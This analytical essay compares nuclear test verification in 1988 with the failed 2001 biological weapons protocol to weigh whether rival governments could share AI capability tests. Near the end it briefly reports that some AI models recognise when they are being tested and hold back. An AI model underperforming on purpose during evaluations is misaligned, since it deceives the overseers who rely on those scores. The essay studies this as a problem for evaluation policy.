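In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, although they had not started on friendly terms. In 2001, governments that had all renounced biological weapons failed to agree on how to check one another's laboratories. The two cases help test whether governments need a common view of a threat before they can share a standard, and whether a common view is enough.

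### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 US president Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the number to bargaining inside the American government. The head of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Foreign monitoring stations could have checked compliance with any of these limits.

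Both governments observed the limit from 1976, but neither ratified the treaty. Some American senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

The usual method relied on the waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. Stations in other countries recorded their magnitude M, and analysts worked out the yield q, the energy released in kilotons, from this formula:

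M = A + B log q + bias correction

Analysts derived A and B from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The bias correction allowed for the rock under each test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a bomb exploded at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, produced a stronger signal than an identical one in Nevada. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

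The American government kept its values secret, but invented values can illustrate the problem. Suppose B is 0.8 and the signal from Kazakhstan is 0.3 units too strong. Without a correction, analysts would overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. If they corrected for only half the bias, the factor would be about 1.54, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal test of 154 kilotons.

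In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested because it did not want to underestimate the tests. During the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such claims on a failure to account for the geology.

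### Two explosions and two methods

President Ronald Reagan preferred an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the yield. Reagan's officials said the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of two for the seismic method. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations could be about as accurate.

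CORRTEX worked only at a site prepared in advance, so it could not detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote that some officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent on a method that could not police a complete test ban would delay demands for one.

The two governments settled the dispute in stages:

1. In November 1987 they began talks on new checks, according to FAS's *TTBT*, a treaty history from the Federation of American Scientists. At a summit in December they agreed to design a joint experiment.
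2. On 30 May 1988 their foreign ministers signed the plan for the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode one bomb at its own site, with both teams present and using their own equipment, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes.
3. On 17 August Soviet scientists watched the explosion in Nevada. The test cost $25 million and had no purpose except to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.
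4. On 14 September the Americans measured an explosion near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviets had let them drill the hole with their own rig.
5. In June 1990 the governments agreed on new verification rules. The US Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield. Both governments still accepted the test as legal. They were right to, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could give a reading anywhere from about 108 to 182 kilotons for a 140-kiloton explosion. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

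The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with bringing about ratification. Van der Vink and Paine think the argument over accuracy had mostly been a cover for a disagreement in Washington about whether to restrict testing at all. Neither was neutral, since Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that wanted a test ban and had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986. But the outcome partly supports them, because the new rules provided for the use of CORRTEX on tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons even though the experiment had not shown it to be more accurate. The experiment probably helped because it gave both governments a procedure they had tried together, at a time when they already wanted better relations.

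The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nuclear testing. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said in a statement that America had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviet government had stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Each country also kept its weapons mainly because of the other.

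### A ban without a way to check it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted part of it in 1992. Negotiators began meeting in 1995 to write a protocol, an additional agreement that would make violations harder to hide.

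*The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) reports that governments negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention wanted incompatible things. Western governments wanted declarations and visits to laboratories. Russia wanted definitions of key terms and permitted quantities of dangerous germs. China and many developing countries wanted technical help and fewer export controls.

The convention permits or bans biological work according to its purpose, since the same germs can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Ward suspects that Russia wanted set limits on quantities to protect illegal work, because a weapons laboratory could have kept its stock just below the limit and claimed innocence. A cutoff score for AI models could be abused in the same way if governments treated every score below it as proof of safety.

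On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the 218-page draft. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he affirmed the "common objective" of strengthening the convention but argued that the draft would not achieve it. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that they changed often. Inspectors would visit a random sample from an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons, and might learn trade secrets or details of American defences against biological attack.

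Earlier that week, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments active in the talks had supported using the draft as the basis for a decision. Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because the protocol needed everyone's consent and some governments would have held out for their demands. Nobody can test that claim, but the governments that supported using the draft as a basis had not necessarily accepted every clause. Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that in December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and the convention's review conference broke up in uproar.

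Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, which an Italian ambassador called the end of a "21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A working group began its last scheduled session in December 2026. Export controls were still disputed after the group's August meeting, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

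| Layer | Nuclear test limit, 1990 | Biological weapons protocol, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Large nuclear tests | Biological weapons |
| Test task | Measure explosions at known sites | Visit laboratories, with no agreement on which ones |
| Measurement protocol | CORRTEX and seismic readings | Not agreed |
| Threshold | 150 kilotons | Forbidden purposes; Russia's proposed quantities not accepted |
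| Consequence | Protest, but no automatic penalty | Consultation or a complaint to the UN Security Council, as under the convention |

### What a pair of cases can establish

The nuclear experiment shows that rivals can share a measurement without first sharing a view of the threat. But governments that condemn the same weapon may still fail to agree on how to check for it, as happened in the biological weapons talks.

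Both cases could be classified differently. American and Soviet leaders shared one important fear, nuclear war. The members of the convention agreed about the weapon but not about who was likely to build it, and Ward points out that some of the negotiating governments were themselves under suspicion. Their failure shows that agreeing on a hazard is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about governments that also agree on who or what is dangerous.

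Two cases also can't show how often rivals succeed or which difference between the cases determined the outcomes. The nuclear talks involved two governments, a few test sites and improving relations, while the biological talks involved dozens of governments and a rule that all had to agree.

Mahley's own comparison with chemical weapons is more informative. Many of the same governments had already accepted regular inspections for those weapons. Mahley explained that the main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be used for weapons work. His explanation supported his government's position, but it suggests that what inspectors can check in practice matters at least as much as whether governments fear the same thing.

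### Agreement without shared reasons

An idea that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1995 helps explain how the nuclear agreement was possible. In what he called "incompletely theorized agreements", people accept the same decision for different reasons. Two judges may both rule for a dismissed worker, for example, one to protect free speech and the other to enforce a contract, without resolving their deeper disagreement. The nuclear test limit resembles their ruling. Sunstein also described the opposite situation, in which people accept a principle but disagree about what it requires in practice, and the biological weapons ban resembles such a principle.

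Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted people worried about present harms and those worried about more distant dangers to cooperate on particular policies without first settling their dispute. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they recommended acting soon because positions in AI policy might harden.

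Stix and Maas regard such agreements as a stopgap for urgent problems and concede that anyone who doubts the urgency can reject the approach. They also warn that careless wording can produce an empty agreement, such as one that only asks developers to build AI responsibly. A promise to use outside testing "where appropriate" is nearly as empty, but specific terms such as "ten attempts per question, refusals switched off" avoid the problem. Their proposal was for communities within AI policy, which can stop cooperating without endangering anyone. Rival governments also have to worry about how the other side will use the results.

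The other theory concerns things that people use together. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied how a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, had worked in the early twentieth century. Trappers, amateur collectors, university officials and professional biologists all contributed to it for different reasons, but they worked with the same specimens, maps and forms. Star and Griesemer called these "boundary objects". Each is flexible enough for every group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. A trapper might care about the payment for a dead animal and a biologist about its place in evolution, but both needed the label to state correctly where and when it was caught.

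A set of virology questions could work the same way for the invented States A and B, which wanted the same score for different reasons. Boundary objects may be an answer to the "structural incommensurability" that some researchers find between AI policies, because they do not require anyone to translate one policy into another. But the museum's trappers and biologists were not trying to defeat each other, so the theory explains how rivals could use the same test but not why they would trust it.

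### Great-power rivalry and threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears gave a reason to expect less. His dissertation, summarized in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to human survival, a problem called macrosecuritization failure. No world authority can act for humanity, so the result depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear two competing views of security, one about protecting humanity from a shared danger and the other about protecting the nation from a rival. When the national view prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

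According to Sears, three things influence which story wins: how stable the balance of power is, how powerful the domestic groups promoting each story are, and what leaders believe about the threats. He studied attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. On this account, the outlook for AI is poor because the United States and China are close competitors and leaders in both countries often describe AI as a national contest.

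Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations of such failures unconvincing. In their study of nuclear weapons and climate change, they look instead at how people think about time, since people warned of extinction have to imagine that humanity's future could end.

The nuclear experiment is consistent with Sears's argument, because sharing a measurement is a much smaller step than taking extraordinary action to save humanity. The history of the test limit also supports him. Before it took effect, both countries were free to test larger bombs, and the director of an American weapons laboratory later said that the United States had collected the data it needed for its new warheads. Over the next 14 years, the two countries set off roughly 500 more underground explosions. The rivals agreed on how to measure a limit that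 barely restrained them, and they might similarly agree on an AI test because no result would require either to hold back a model.

### What rivals could safely work on

Sears's theory concerns whether rivals want to cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers the risks of cooperating. It assesses four research areas by whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

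| Area | Example | Main dangers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware or security; a partner plants a back door | Easier |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the rules to suit themselves | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | A partner misuses or tampers with it | Harder |
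| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities | Methods, secrets or access to models leak | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues use "protocols" for written procedures in general. But sharing the measurement protocol of a weapons test would carry many of the dangers they list under evaluations, because the other side could learn from it how to get the best performance out of a model.

A shared test could help a rival in several ways. Testers use techniques to bring out a model's full ability, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve its products. The instruction to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved language models' results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some systems. A developer who wants a dangerous model can also use a test's numerical score to check whether the latest version is closer to that goal. Joint testing may also give a partner privileged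 access to models and computers.

Governments can reduce these dangers by sharing tests on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements, but this leaves out the catastrophic capabilities that make a shared standard worth having. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure systems that let one side run a test without seeing the questions. Such systems might allow governments to share tests for catastrophic capabilities, but both governments would have to trust the system.

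The ranking rests on the researchers' judgement of technical risks. They did not measure how much information leaks in practice, and they left the benefits of each area for later work. Cooperation in an easy area can also be of limited use. For example, a reliable way to confirm how much computing power a developer used would be useful mostly to governments that had agreed to report or limit it.

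### Where the nuclear analogy breaks

An explosion's yield doesn't depend on who measures it. CORRTEX and the seismic stations had different flaws but measured the same quantity, so combining independent measurements could give analysts a more accurate estimate. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within a factor of 1.5.

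A model's score depends on the testers' prompts, tools and effort. Suppose one laboratory gets 20 per cent on a set of hacking tasks and another, with better tools, gets 45. The higher score is a better guide to what the model can do than the average, because it shows that an attacker with similar tools could do at least that well. Weak testing always makes a model look less capable, so adding more weak tests will not cancel the error. TC260 also reports that some models recognise a test and hold back, which a bomb cannot do.

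Telling Soviet scientists that an American bomb had released 140 kilotons taught them little about how to build one. But someone given two hundred questions about growing a virus, with expert answers, could train a model on them. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but then the other government has to accept a score it cannot check.

Calibration is easier to transfer from nuclear testing to AI. Seismologists needed a few explosions of known size before they could interpret the signals from a site. Similarly, testers in two countries could run the same open-weight model under identical settings and look for the cause of any difference in their results. Institutes have already found such differences in joint tests. The testers could use harmless tasks, since they would be checking each other's equipment and methods. Matching scores would not prove that either country's testers had found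 everything the model could do.
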